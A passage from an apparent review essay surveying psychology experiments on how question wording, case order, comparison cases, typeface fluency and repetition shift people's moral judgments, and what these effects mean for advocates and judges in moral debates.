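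O'Hara's team gave 740 people 15 short stories, including ones about trolley cases, incest, lying and drunk driving. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how much they agreed that the act in each story was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. Each person saw only one of these adjectives, and half saw it with "morally" in front. Average condemnation was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57.

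The adverb mattered most in stories about someone eating disgustingly, where it lowered condemnation from 4.09 to 3.37. That is a reasonable distinction, since bad table manners can be wrong without being *morally* wrong. Neither the adjective nor the adverb made a detectable difference in the stories about deceit and drunk driving. The adjective mattered most in the stories about disgust and victimless taboos, but even there the differences didn't move the average judgment across the midpoint. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare experiments that use different terms.

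Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It’s not right but it’s permitted*, thought this too quick, because a small difference may still be meaningful. They gave 660 people a dilemma in which a small moral transgression would prevent a larger harm. Each participant judged the act three times, once when it was legal, once when it carried four years in jail, and once with no mention of the law. Each time, they rated it in six different terms on a seven-point scale. Average condemnation was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law was not mentioned and 4.37 when the act was illegal. The law affected answers for every term, but it accounted for almost twice as much of the variation for "impermissible" as for any other term.

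Their design may exaggerate how differently people use these words, because someone who has to answer six similar questions in a row will assume that they mean different things. But the result helps explain a finding they cite from Gold, Pulford and Colman. In one trolley dilemma, more people said that the agent should divert the trolley than said that diverting it was permissible. Taken literally this makes no sense, since nobody should do what is impermissible, but it makes more sense if "permissible" leads some people to think about what the law would allow.

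Unlike the other influences here, the wording of the question is usually outside the advocates' control. An advocate can choose how to describe the case, but both sides usually have to argue over the same question, and the judge has to answer it as worded. If "wrong" draws slightly more condemnation than "blameworthy", using "wrong" in the question helps accusers and using "blameworthy" helps defenders, however well they argue. Whoever sets the question could choose the term that fits the purpose of the verdict, or ask in two ways and check whether the answers agree.

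### Cases judged alone and side by side

How judges are asked to respond can matter more than how the question is worded. In *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report five experiments that changed only the task. They used six pairs of dilemmas. In one dilemma of each pair, someone kills a person indirectly, through some mechanism, to save five others. In the other, someone kills a person directly and with horrible violence to save 100.

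In the first experiment, 305 people rated how right or wrong the killings were, with higher ratings meaning more right. Among those who saw only one type, the indirect killings averaged 1.32 and the direct killings 0.13. Among those who saw both types on the same page, the indirect killings averaged 0.50 and the direct killings 0.59.

The number of lives probably explains much of this. It is hard to judge how much 100 lives should count for without a smaller number to compare, but the violence is shocking on its own. Landy and colleagues call the result a reversal, which is too strong a word for this experiment. The change between the two tasks was statistically significant, but when people saw both killings the difference was only 0.09, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 3. It is safer to say that the preference disappeared. The published article, *Moral preference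 reversals*, also reports the reversal in further experiments, including one where the same people judged the cases both separately and together.

The other tasks produced much larger shifts. In a matching task, participants fill in a missing number so that two killings are equally right. For example, someone might decide that killing directly to save 20 people is as right as killing indirectly to save five. She should then judge killing directly to save 100 more right than killing indirectly to save five. Matching answers implied a preference for the direct killing in 92% of the pairs, but people who simply chose between the two killings favoured it in only 60%. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, the figures were 86% and 53%. Students who trusted their intuitions more were somewhat more likely to contradict themselves.

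Part of the explanation may be that the matching task assumes that some number of lives is enough. A participant who thinks that no number would justify a violent killing has no natural way to say so, and any number she writes down makes her seem willing to make the trade. If so, the task misrepresents her view more than it shows that her view is unstable.

In the joint rating task, the judge learns how many people the other killing would save, but this does not necessarily improve her judgment. The comparison may correct her neglect of numbers, or it may lead her to give numbers more weight than she thinks they deserve. An advocate can also exploit the effect by choosing the comparison. For example, someone defending a violent act that saved 100 people would benefit from mentioning a milder act that saved five. Her opponent cannot cancel this effect by restating the same facts, but can offer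 a different comparison, such as a case where someone saved 100 people without killing anyone.

### When the judge sees both wordings

If one advocate says that 200 people will live and the other says that 400 will die, the judge hears both wordings, but some evidence suggests that this does not eliminate framing effects. McDonald and colleagues pooled within-subjects experiments from 19 articles and found a *d* of 0.67, which is not comparable with the between-subjects figure but is clearly above zero. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing on the same people and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments. Even professional philosophers show framing effects.

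Within-subjects experiments are an imperfect guide to debates, however, because researchers often try to stop people from noticing that two versions match, as they did by changing the characters' names in the week-apart experiment. An opponent in a debate would point out that the two descriptions are of the same outcome. Frisch's mixed results with the disease problem suggest that this would persuade some judges and not others.

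A judge who accepts that A and C are the same programme knows that her answers should match, but not what the answer should be. She may keep the one she gave first, in which case her verdict is consistent but still due to the first speaker's wording. A researcher could check for this by telling half the judges about lives saved first and the other half about deaths first, then telling everyone that the outcomes are identical and comparing their final verdicts. If the two groups still differ, pointing out the equivalence has not removed the framing effect, even if it has made each judge consistent.

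Real advocates would also word their cases less even-handedly than the experiments do. Each standard version of the disease problem describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths. A supporter of the certain programme would say that it saves 200 people and that the gamble will probably let all 600 die. Her opponent would say that the certain programme condemns 400 people to death and that the gamble could save everyone. This contrast could move judges further than either standard version. A judge who heard both speeches would hear each programme described at its best and its worst. The effects might cancel, or she might side with the speech she found more striking, and showing judges both standard wordings would not show which happens.

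## Experiments on the order in which moral cases are judged

An advocate can change a judge's verdict on an act, without changing its description, by having the judge consider a different act first. The usual demonstration uses two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch case, someone pulls a lever to divert the trolley onto a side-track, and in the footbridge case, someone pushes a man into its path. Both acts kill one person to save five, but most people accept the switch and reject the push. People who have just judged the push approve less of the switch, while the order has much less effect on verdicts about the push.

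In a 2015 study of about 1,400 academics, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to rate each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, moving from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side (*d* = 0.62). The push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.18). Of the people who saw the switch first, 24% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first. So for at least a fifth of the participants, the order determined whether they rated the two acts the same. Andow's *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* cites several earlier studies in which people also approved of the switch less when it came second.

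### What the earlier case has to be like

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, had two groups rate five ways of saving three railway workers from a runaway train, each at the cost of one life. One group began with pushing a person in front of the train and ended with diverting the train by a switch, and the other group rated the acts in reverse order. When separate groups of 20 people rated one act each, 80% disagreed with the push and 15% with the switch. Starting with the switch made little difference to the ratings that followed, but starting with the push lowered all of them. People who disagreed with one act nearly always disagreed with the next, but agreeing with one act did not make people more likely to agree with the next.

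Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in a conference paper also called *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, ran five experiments to find out which feature of the push case lowers ratings of the switch case when people judge the push first. People who had judged the push first gave the switch 3.28 on average on a six-point scale of agreement, against 4.02 from those who judged it alone. Other participants first read either a news story about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual girl in an online game, or a story about a brother and sister who sleep together. They rated the switch about as highly as people who had read nothing, so the effect isn't simply due to the push being upsetting.

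The order effect seems to depend on whether the earlier case also sacrifices one person to save others. When Wiegmann and Okan changed the story so that pushing the man saved nobody, it had no detectable effect on ratings of the switch. When pushing him saved 100 people, participants disapproved of the push less, and their approval of the switch fell less. A story about a doctor who kills a healthy person to give his organs to three patients also lowered ratings of the switch, though less than the push did.

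Two experiments also tested whether approval of one act would carry over to later ones. Some participants had to justify their verdict on the switch case before judging the other acts, and some began with an easy case in which a rescuer can reach either three people or one. Neither change made participants judge the later acts more favourably. Each experiment used only a few dozen students, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

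The most useful result for an advocate is that people who only read about the push marked down the switch as much as people who had judged the push. An advocate can therefore get the same effect by describing the comparison case, without asking the judge for a verdict on it.

### Philosophers and their principles

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, although philosophers who teach trolley problems every year might be expected to be the hardest to sway. Participants judged trolley problems and two other kinds of paired cases. One kind contrasted harmful acts with harmful omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer your own. The other concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than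 one who gets home safely.

The participants then said whether they accepted general principles, including the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers often use this doctrine to explain why the push is worse than the switch. Among philosophers who had seen a case like the push first, 73% rated the two cases the same and 46% endorsed the doctrine. Among those who had seen the switch first, 54% rated them the same and 62% endorsed it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also analysed the participants with a PhD who specialised or were competent in ethics. Of these, 62% endorsed the doctrine when the order of two pairs of cases encouraged them to see a difference, and 29% did when it discouraged them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman picked out this subgroup afterwards, so the size of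 the gap is less certain than the overall result.

If the finding is right, the philosophers were choosing a principle to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had produced. Appealing to that principle might then fail to correct a biased verdict, since the principle would carry the same bias. Non-philosophers' views of the doctrine did not follow the order in this way, perhaps because they didn't connect an abstract question with the trolley cases they had read several pages earlier.

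### Slowing the experts down

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the 2015 study to give expertise its best chance. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. A random half were asked to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of each case. This half also had to wait 15 seconds after each case before the question appeared. They seem to have taken the request seriously, because their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, against 49 for everyone else.

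Reflection had some influence on the answers: 39% of those told to reflect gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected both groups about equally, and it affected philosophers about as much as other academics. The study had enough participants to have a very good chance of detecting even a small difference.

Among the philosophers, 77% knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine, 40% said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, and 20% claimed expertise on the subject. None of these groups was measurably less affected by order. Professors who specialised in ethics were, if anything, more affected: 26% of them rated the two acts the same when the switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. There were only 99 of these specialists, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against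 reading much into one of many subgroup comparisons. The subgroups showed no benefit from expertise, but they were too small to rule out a modest one.

Expertise did not protect philosophers from framing effects either. Each participant saw two disasters, a disease outbreak and a nuclear meltdown, one described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths. In the first case they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, and 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said they were experts on framing effects also showed the effect.

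Answers to the second disaster, which was described with the opposite wording, were closer to an even split, presumably because some people stuck with the type of option they had just chosen. Seeing both wordings therefore weakened the framing effect on average, though the first wording may still have decided many individual answers.

The carry-over from cases to principles did not reappear. 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to show whether the earlier result was a fluke.

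The choice of case did affect endorsement, however. Half of the participants had read about a rescuer who pushes a man by hand, and the other half about a rescuer who uses a lever to drop a man through a trapdoor. The doctrine treats these cases alike, because in both the man's death is the means of saving the others. Yet 60% of the non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading about the push, compared with 50% after reading about the trapdoor. The difference among philosophers was in the same direction but could be due to chance.

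The philosopher Regina Rini finds the results for experts puzzling. If you asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a child drowning in front of you and give nothing to relieve global poverty, he wouldn't need to work out his answer, because he has been giving it for forty years. Philosophers who know the trolley cases should likewise remember what they think, whatever order the questions come in. Rini suspects that those who were swayed by the order had no settled view to remember. This would do little harm to philosophy as long as they don't base arguments on their intuitions about those cases.

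The question about stable opinions was meant to test this, but Rini replies that academics don't like to call their own professional opinions unstable, so some will have said theirs were stable when they weren't. She may be right, but if so, someone choosing a judge could not identify the candidates swayed by the order of the cases by asking whether their minds are made up.

### Legal cases

Trolley cases are far-fetched, so Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, wrote pairs of cases that a court could plausibly face. Order effects are a particular concern for courts because later courts follow earlier decisions, so if the chance timing of cases affects the first ruling, it also affects later ones. The paper's five experiments had 1,023 participants, nearly all of them lay people.

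In one experiment, 199 people imagined being a judge whom a patient and a hospital had asked for guidance. The patient wanted to end his life at the hospital so that his organs could save two other people. He had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. 62% of participants granted the multiple sclerosis patient's request when they judged his case first, compared with 39% when they judged it after the depression case.

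The depression case was slightly less stable than Troop and Lagnado suggest. They call it stable because its average acceptability hardly changed (33 out of 100 when it came first, 27 when it came second). But the share of participants who granted the request fell from 21% to 9% when the case followed the more acceptable one, a statistically significant drop.

The next experiment drew on the English prosecution of two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. Participants acted as jurors in two versions of the story. In one, a starving captain and mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice while he sleeps. In the other, all three draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. Among participants who judged the apprentice's case first, 71% convicted the killers, compared with 37% among those who judged the captain's case first.

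Judgments of the captain case were stable this time, while judgments of the apprentice case moved away from the verdict that came before. After judging the captain's death, which was more acceptable, participants rated the defence in the apprentice case at 36 out of 100 for reasonableness, compared with 52 when they judged that case first. Convictions rose from 71% to 82%, a difference that could be chance on its own. But when Troop and Lagnado repeated the experiment with new participants, 71% convicted the apprentice's killers after reading that case alone, and 92% did after judging the captain case. In the moral research that Troop and Lagnado knew of, verdicts had always moved closer to the earlier one.

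### Consistency or salience

Psychologists have two main explanations for case order effects. According to the consistency explanation, people want to look principled, so someone who has condemned the push feels bound to condemn the switch. The second verdict should then move towards the first, whichever case comes first. According to the salience explanation, the earlier case makes people notice something they would want to take into account in the later one. If so, order might change only one of the two verdicts, and in either direction.

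The consistency explanation fits the switch and multiple sclerosis cases but can't account for the apprentice case. It is also hard to reconcile with Wiegmann and Okan's finding that reading a case is enough to produce an order effect, because a person who has given no verdict has no earlier verdict to look consistent with. Most jurors in the shipwreck experiment also placed little value on consistency, since 88% said that each legal case should be decided on its own merits and only 12% said that similar cases should be treated the same.

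Salience seems a more promising explanation for the apprentice case. Perhaps the captain's story makes people realise that the sailors could have drawn lots, which makes killing the weakest man in his sleep look worse. If so, telling people this directly should have the same effect. Troop and Lagnado first added closing speeches in which the prosecutor pointed out, in deliberately flat language, that the sailors could have drawn lots. Of the people who read these speeches, 75% convicted, compared with 71% without them and 92% after the captain case.

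A follow-up experiment used a livelier speech about the *Essex*, a whaling ship that a sperm whale sank in 1820. The starving survivors drew lots, and the captain's 17-year-old cousin lost and turned down the captain's offer of protection. After this speech, 68% convicted, compared with 63% after a neutral speech.

Troop and Lagnado conclude that their results give salience little support, but the *Essex* result is weaker evidence against it than it looks. When they asked participants what the accused could have done differently, 37% of those who had read about the *Essex* mentioned a fairer way of choosing the victim, against 9% of the others. So the speech gave the idea to perhaps 28% of its readers. Judging the captain case had raised convictions by 21 percentage points. If the idea of a lottery was the whole cause, and nearly everyone got it from the captain case, the *Essex* speech should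 have raised convictions by about six points. It raised them by five, and an experiment with 200 people is too small to distinguish a rise of six points from none. Some readers may have noticed the lottery without mentioning it, in which case the predicted rise would be larger.

In another test, students discussed the apprentice case in groups of up to six, in the hope that somebody would think of drawing lots. Afterwards 72% of them individually convicted, the same share as among students who had decided alone. Everyone judged only one case, so the experiment doesn't show whether deliberation would reduce an order effect. Most students kept to their group's verdict: 57 of the 64 whose group convicted also did so individually, as did 17 of the 21 whose group acquitted. Nobody recorded the discussions, so these students may have found the arguments convincing or may just have stood by what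 they had agreed.

Another possible explanation is that making one life-or-death decision makes people stricter about the next, whatever the first was about. In both legal pairs, participants were harsher on each case when it came second, though for the captain case the difference could be chance. The trolley cases don't fit this pattern, because participants judged the push slightly more favorably when it came second. To test this explanation on legal cases, an experimenter would have to put an unrelated case first, as Wiegmann and Okan did with the neglected baby.

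### Learning from the first case

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) that an effect of case order on people's verdicts is not necessarily a bias. When people give a verdict after each case, they may rationally judge a later case differently because they learned something from an earlier one. Horne and Livengood call this an updating effect, and reserve the term "ordering effect" for differences measured only after people have seen every case. In most experiments on case order, people give verdicts as they go through the cases.

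They add that the order of events can itself be evidence, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile. They also point out that order affects perceptual judgments, so anyone who rejected every source of belief that is sensitive to order would have to reject perception.

Learning could even explain why order affects judgments of the switch but not of the push. Someone might be certain that the push is wrong but only fairly confident that the switch is right. If she then noticed that both trade one life for five, it would be sensible for her to revise her judgment of the switch, which she holds less firmly.

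Schwitzgebel accepts that novices may learn something from the first case. But he doubts that many philosophers learned anything in a few minutes with familiar cases that would justify changing their minds about them. On perception, he replies that the size and frequency of the effects are what matter, and he and Cushman found order effects in every type of moral case they tried. He also points out that participants answered the question about the doctrine of the double effect after seeing all the cases, so the shift in endorsement was a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's definition.

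His point about experts is good, but his point about the doctrine is much weaker because the 2015 study failed to reproduce that result. Whether lay judges are learning or just drifting therefore remains largely untested. A researcher could test this by showing two groups both cases in opposite orders and asking for verdicts only at the end. If people learn from the cases, both groups should reach the same verdicts. If the verdicts still differ, at least one group is wrong because of the order in which it saw the cases.

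Horne and Livengood also doubt that judging two cases in an experiment has any lasting influence on what philosophers believe. Schwitzgebel agrees, but says he worries that their opinions are unstable, changing from one occasion to the next. An effect that lasts only until the verdict still matters to a defendant.

### Who chooses the comparison

Judges are unlikely to correct for order effects on their own. Instructions to reflect on other variants didn't help the academics, and 61% of the jurors in the shipwreck experiment said that the first case had not influenced their second verdict. Some were no doubt right, but the first case did shift the group's second verdicts overall.

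Randomising the order stops either advocate from choosing it, but averaging over judges doesn't recover the verdict they would have given without a comparison. In the 2015 study, the switch averaged 3.7 over both orders, between its rating on its own (3.2) and its rating after the push (4.2). Cases already reach the courts in an essentially random order, and Troop and Lagnado see this as part of the problem because nobody can foresee or control the order. They suggest that courts might follow precedent less rigidly where there are few earlier decisions.

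Showing the cases side by side removes the sequence and lets the judge adjust both verdicts. But someone still has to choose which cases to show together, and the comparison still influences the verdicts. Landy and colleagues found that a preference between two killings disappeared when people rated them on the same page.

The remaining option is for an opponent to bring up the case that the first speaker left out. Since reading about a case can work as well as judging it, this should be possible within a speech. But the failed speeches in the shipwreck experiments suggest that a passing mention isn't enough, and that the opponent may have to tell the second story as fully as the first, which a debate may not leave time for.

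The choice of comparison case can clearly sway moral judgments, and on present evidence it helps accusers more than defenders. Someone attacking the switch can bring up the push or the organ transplant. Someone attacking the apprentice's killers can bring up a milder killing, so even a more acceptable case can increase condemnation. Defenders gained half a point when academics who had just judged the switch rated the trapdoor killing 4.3 instead of 4.8, but the push alone hurt the switch by more than that, and the easy rescue case did not help it. All of this evidence comes from a handful of stories, and a defender might do better with a different one, such as a pilot who steers a crashing plane away from a crowded street towards an emptier one. No participant heard the push, then the pilot, and then judged the switch, which is roughly what a debate judge would do.

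Banning comparisons between cases wouldn't make sense either, because much of ethics and nearly all of the common law work by reasoning from one case to another. A judge who changes her mind about the switch case after considering another may have noticed a real similarity between them. Troop and Lagnado describe an experiment by Feldman and colleagues in which participants judged a musician who had sampled 8% of someone else's work. Their verdicts depended on whether they had read a precedent in which 1% was never a breach of copyright or one in which 50% always was. Both precedents were relevant, and a lawyer on either side could properly have cited the one that helped.

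An opponent with no rival case can still argue that the comparison is bad, for example because the rescuer uses the man on the footbridge as a means but not the man on the side-track. That reply relies on the doctrine of the double effect. If the 2012 result holds up after all, judges who have just condemned the push will be less willing to accept that doctrine.

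## Experiments on repetition and ease of reading

Rewording a case, or putting another case before it, changes what the judge reads, but a clearer typeface or a repeated sentence gives her no new information. If typeface or repetition changes her verdict, it is much harder to argue that she was responding to information than when framing does.

### Why ease might matter

Readers have a rough sense of how much effort a text takes. According to fluency theory, they use this feeling as evidence about what they are reading, usually without noticing its source. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that people were more likely to believe statements in colours that stood out from the background than statements in fainter colours. Ease can also make new things seem familiar, because familiar things are easier to take in. Easy reading is mildly pleasant too, so a judge who mistakes that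 pleasure for part of her reaction to a misdeed may find the misdeed less bad.

A change in how easy something is to process may affect judgment more than the level of ease itself. Readers soon get used to a faint typeface but notice when the print suddenly becomes clear, and a sudden change is more likely to be informative. In experiments on belief, clear print made a statement seem truer only when the statements before it were harder to read. Similarly, repeated statements seemed truer when the list also contained new ones, but not when every statement was a repeat. If moral judgment works the same way, an advocate who is easy to follow gains most by speaking after someone who is not.

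Another theory predicts nearly the opposite. Print that is hard to read may make the task seem difficult, so readers slow down and reason more carefully. On one influential view, quick emotional reactions favour individual rights, such as the right not to be killed to save five others, while slower reasoning favours utilitarian answers, which choose the best overall outcome. Hard print should then make people more willing to sacrifice one person, and perhaps calmer about wrongdoing in general. Since one theory predicts that easy text softens verdicts and the other that hard text does, almost any result will fit one of them.

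### Fonts

Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*, showed people a series of moral violations, such as a family eating its dead dog, in type that was easy or difficult to read. Sometimes the type was as easy to read as that of the previous violations, and sometimes it changed. People rated violations as less wrong when the type suddenly became easier to read than when it suddenly became harder.

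*Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?* (Nadarevic and Kroneisen, 2020) reports five studies of the effect, with 694 people in total. Two studies varied the background of the text, two varied the font and the last varied the spaces between words. None reproduced the effect, though people's feelings about the scenarios did strongly affect the ratings. The studies averaged about 140 people each, so any one of them could have missed a small effect, but five failures with three ways of making text hard to read suggest that the original result was a fluke or that the effect is too small to matter much.

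Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018), in *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, tested the theory about careful reasoning on 51 psychology students in Granada. In one dilemma, the reader is hiding with other people and has to decide whether to smother her own baby to save the rest. The students read half of the dilemmas in an ordinary font and half in hard-to-read pale grey italics, and rated how appropriate each sacrifice was from 1 to 6. The average rating was 3.29 for the italics and 3.01 for the ordinary font.

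The whole difference came from the 26 students who read the hard font first. They averaged 3.61 for the hard font and 3.06 for the easy one. The other 25 averaged 2.96 for both, even though switching from easy to hard print should make people notice fluency. When Spears and colleagues compared only the first half of each student's answers, which removes the problem of order, the difference was on the border of statistical significance. They also didn't find the larger effect they had predicted for dilemmas involving direct physical violence, where careful reasoning should have had the most emotion to overcome.

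Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022) found the reverse of Laham and colleagues' result in three experiments on corporate behaviour, reported in *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*. People judged a company's misdeeds less unethical when the report was hard to read, but only if they scored high on moral relativism, roughly the view that right and wrong depend on circumstances rather than fixed principles. Reading difficulty made no difference to judgments of responsible behaviour.

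Grolleau and colleagues argue that corporate misdeeds involve a dilemma, such as pollution against profit, and that hard-to-read print leads people to weigh the consequences instead of just reacting. But thinking longer about a polluted river could just as easily lead someone to judge the polluter more harshly. The effect occurs with one kind of act and one kind of person, so it needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

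The claim that hard-to-read fonts make people reason better is itself in doubt. It goes back to a 2007 report by Adam Alter and colleagues that people did better in such a font on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. As Spears and colleagues acknowledge, Meyer and colleagues failed to replicate the benefit in 2015, and Thompson and colleagues found it only in people of high cognitive ability. Alter and two of his co-authors have replied that analytical thinking doesn't always lead to more correct answers. Hard-to-read fonts could still affect moral judgment, because longer thought might change a verdict, but this reply gives no reason to expect a change in any particular direction.

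Reading in a foreign language is harder, and several experiments had suggested that it makes people's answers to moral dilemmas more utilitarian. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021), in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments*, got inconsistent results from two preregistered studies. *Black and white thinking* re-examines the claim that a black-and-white background makes moral judgments more extreme. It reports no influence of background colour among 8,602 French speakers, or in two replications with 365 and 215 English speakers. The look of the page probably has little effect on moral verdicts, and where it seems to have one, it is unclear which side it favours.

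### Well-written arguments

Whoever runs a debate can put both sides in the same typeface, but making them write equally well is much harder. There is little evidence on whether fluent prose makes a moral argument more convincing, independently of the reasons it gives. The font experiments changed how short descriptions of acts looked and did not test differences in how arguments were written.

Experiments with hard-to-read fonts do not settle whether fluent prose affects how people judge moral arguments. A badly organised paragraph takes far more effort to read than grey italics do, so fluent prose might have an effect even if fonts have none. But clear writing also helps readers follow the reasons, and a judge who prefers an argument because she understood it has not made a mistake. To separate the effect of easier reading from that of better understanding, an experimenter would need two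 versions of an argument that readers understand equally well, as shown by questions about the content, but that differ in how tiring they are to read.

She would also need to let an opponent reply. If changes in fluency affect judges more than its level does, a clear reply to a clumsy speech might get an extra advantage, and the effects of fluency might cancel out when two speeches are equally fluent. They would be more likely to cancel out if both sides had a language model write their speeches.

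### Reading about the same wrong again

Repetition also makes a text easier to take in, and there is much better evidence that repetition affects moral judgment. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before (the illusory truth effect). Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, asked whether repetition also affects moral judgments when belief stays the same.

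Effron and Raj used 12 false headlines about American politics that had circulated online. The 138 participants first saw six of them four times each, rating how interesting, engaging, funny or well-written they were. They were then told that all 12 headlines were false and asked how unethical it would be to publish each one. Condemnation averaged 66.4 out of 100 for the familiar headlines and 70.4 for the new ones, a *d* of 0.26 based on the difference between each person's ratings of the two sets. Participants did not believe the familiar headlines noticeably more (1.45 against 1.43 on a four-point scale), but they said they were more likely to share them. In later experiments, a single earlier exposure was enough to reduce condemnation.

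Effron and Raj suggested that a familiar falsehood can feel true even to someone who knows it is false, and that this makes spreading it seem more excusable. That explanation fits only judgments about spreading information, but Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, extended the finding to other kinds of wrongdoing in seven experiments with 3,301 participants. People judged business misconduct and everyday wrongs to be less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had read the same descriptions before.

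In two of these experiments, with 1,261 people in total, repetition lowered ratings of corporate wrongdoing by about three points out of 100 (*d* = 0.25). If individual changes follow a bell curve, about 60% of people judged the repeated wrongs more leniently and 40% judged them more harshly. The split would be even if repetition had no effect.

Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested whether repetition has these effects outside a short laboratory session. For 15 days they sent 607 Americans five text messages a day, each containing a headline about corporate wrongdoing, such as one about headphones that exploded in a man's ear. Participants replied to each with how interesting they found it. On day 16 they rated eight headlines they had received and eight new ones, all 16 false.

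Ratings of unethicality averaged 79.40 for the repeated headlines and 80.85 for the new ones. The effect (*d* = 0.12) was half as large as in the laboratory experiments, even though people saw some of the headlines up to 16 times. Again assuming a bell curve, about 55% of people were more lenient towards the repeated wrongs. When Pillai and colleagues asked what the study was about, only 17 of the 607 participants mentioned moral judgment or fading feelings, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

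Each additional repetition had a smaller effect. Pillai and colleagues estimated that each doubling of the number of views lowered condemnation by about 0.55 points, so the second view lowered it as much as the ninth to sixteenth combined. This would explain why one of Effron's earlier experiments found a drop between the first and second readings but no detectable drop between the second and sixth.

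*Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) is a registered report, which a journal accepts before the results are known. Using a larger and more recent set of headlines, it also found that repetition reduced condemnation of spreading false news. The evidence on other wrongs still comes mostly from Effron and his co-authors.

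### Less anger, more belief

The leading explanation is that people partly judge how wrong something is by how angry it makes them, and their anger fades as they read repeated reports of the same wrong, such as a company hurting animals. In the text-message study, participants felt less angry about the repeated wrongs. In the statistical analysis, this accounted for about 0.97 of the 1.43 points by which repetition lowered condemnation. Participants also found the repeated wrongs slightly less unusual, which accounted for another 0.25 points.

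This kind of analysis cannot show that anger caused the verdicts, because something else might have lowered both. Effron's other evidence is more persuasive. The moral repetition effect disappeared when he told participants to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion.

Repetition made the wrongs seem less serious, but it also made the reports of them seem truer. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), repeated headlines averaged 51.1 and new ones 47.3. Pillai and colleagues found no sign that the extra belief increased condemnation, as one might expect given that a real injury is more upsetting than an invented one. If anything, greater belief went with slightly more leniency, though the link was too weak to be sure of. They speculate that people who like to think the world is fair are more motivated to find excuses for real wrongs than for fictional ones.

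When the facts are in dispute, repeating an accusation makes it more credible but also makes the act seem less unethical. A crude way to combine the two effects is to treat the truth rating as the probability that the act took place and multiply it by the unethicality rating. The result is about 38 for new headlines and 41 for repeated ones, so repetition helps the accuser slightly overall. When both sides agree on what happened, as in every trolley case and many other moral disputes, repetition only reduces condemnation.

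A defender who denies the act usually has to describe it. The survey article *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* reports that a single exposure can raise belief in a false story even when a fact-checking service has flagged it. His denial may therefore make the accusation more believable, and may also make the alleged act seem less serious.

### When both sides describe the act

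An accuser and a defender who wants to excuse the act both have to describe it, so repeating the description could soften the verdict whichever of them does it. None of these experiments tests this with an accuser and a defender. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which several sources report the same wrong.

Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, point out that hearing about a wrong from several sources could also make it seem worse, since it suggests that many people disapprove. In one supplementary experiment, 1,003 British participants read headlines about the same corporate misdeeds from different news outlets. They still condemned the repeated misdeeds less than the new ones, with average ratings of 68.65 and 70.52. In another, 807 people saw the same headlines in posts by different social media users, and the average ratings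 were 72.58 for repeated misdeeds and 75.67 for new ones.

The effect therefore does not depend on hearing the story from the same person each time. But none of these sources defended the company or gave an argument. Outrage from one speaker and excuses from the other might affect a judge far more than a slight loss of anger does.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much repetition could weaken an accuser's case. The drop of 3.09 points in the social media experiment is about 0.11 of the standard deviation of individual ratings, and the drop of 1.87 points in the news experiment is about 0.06. If judges would otherwise split evenly and their leanings follow a bell curve, condemnation would fall from 50% to about 45% with the first drop or 47% with the second. Each drop is the combined effect of two previous exposures, so assuming a loss of 0.10 for every retelling is too pessimistic.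 Repetition would hardly matter to judges who already lean strongly one way. Participants in the text-message study still rated the repeated wrongs at 79 out of 100.

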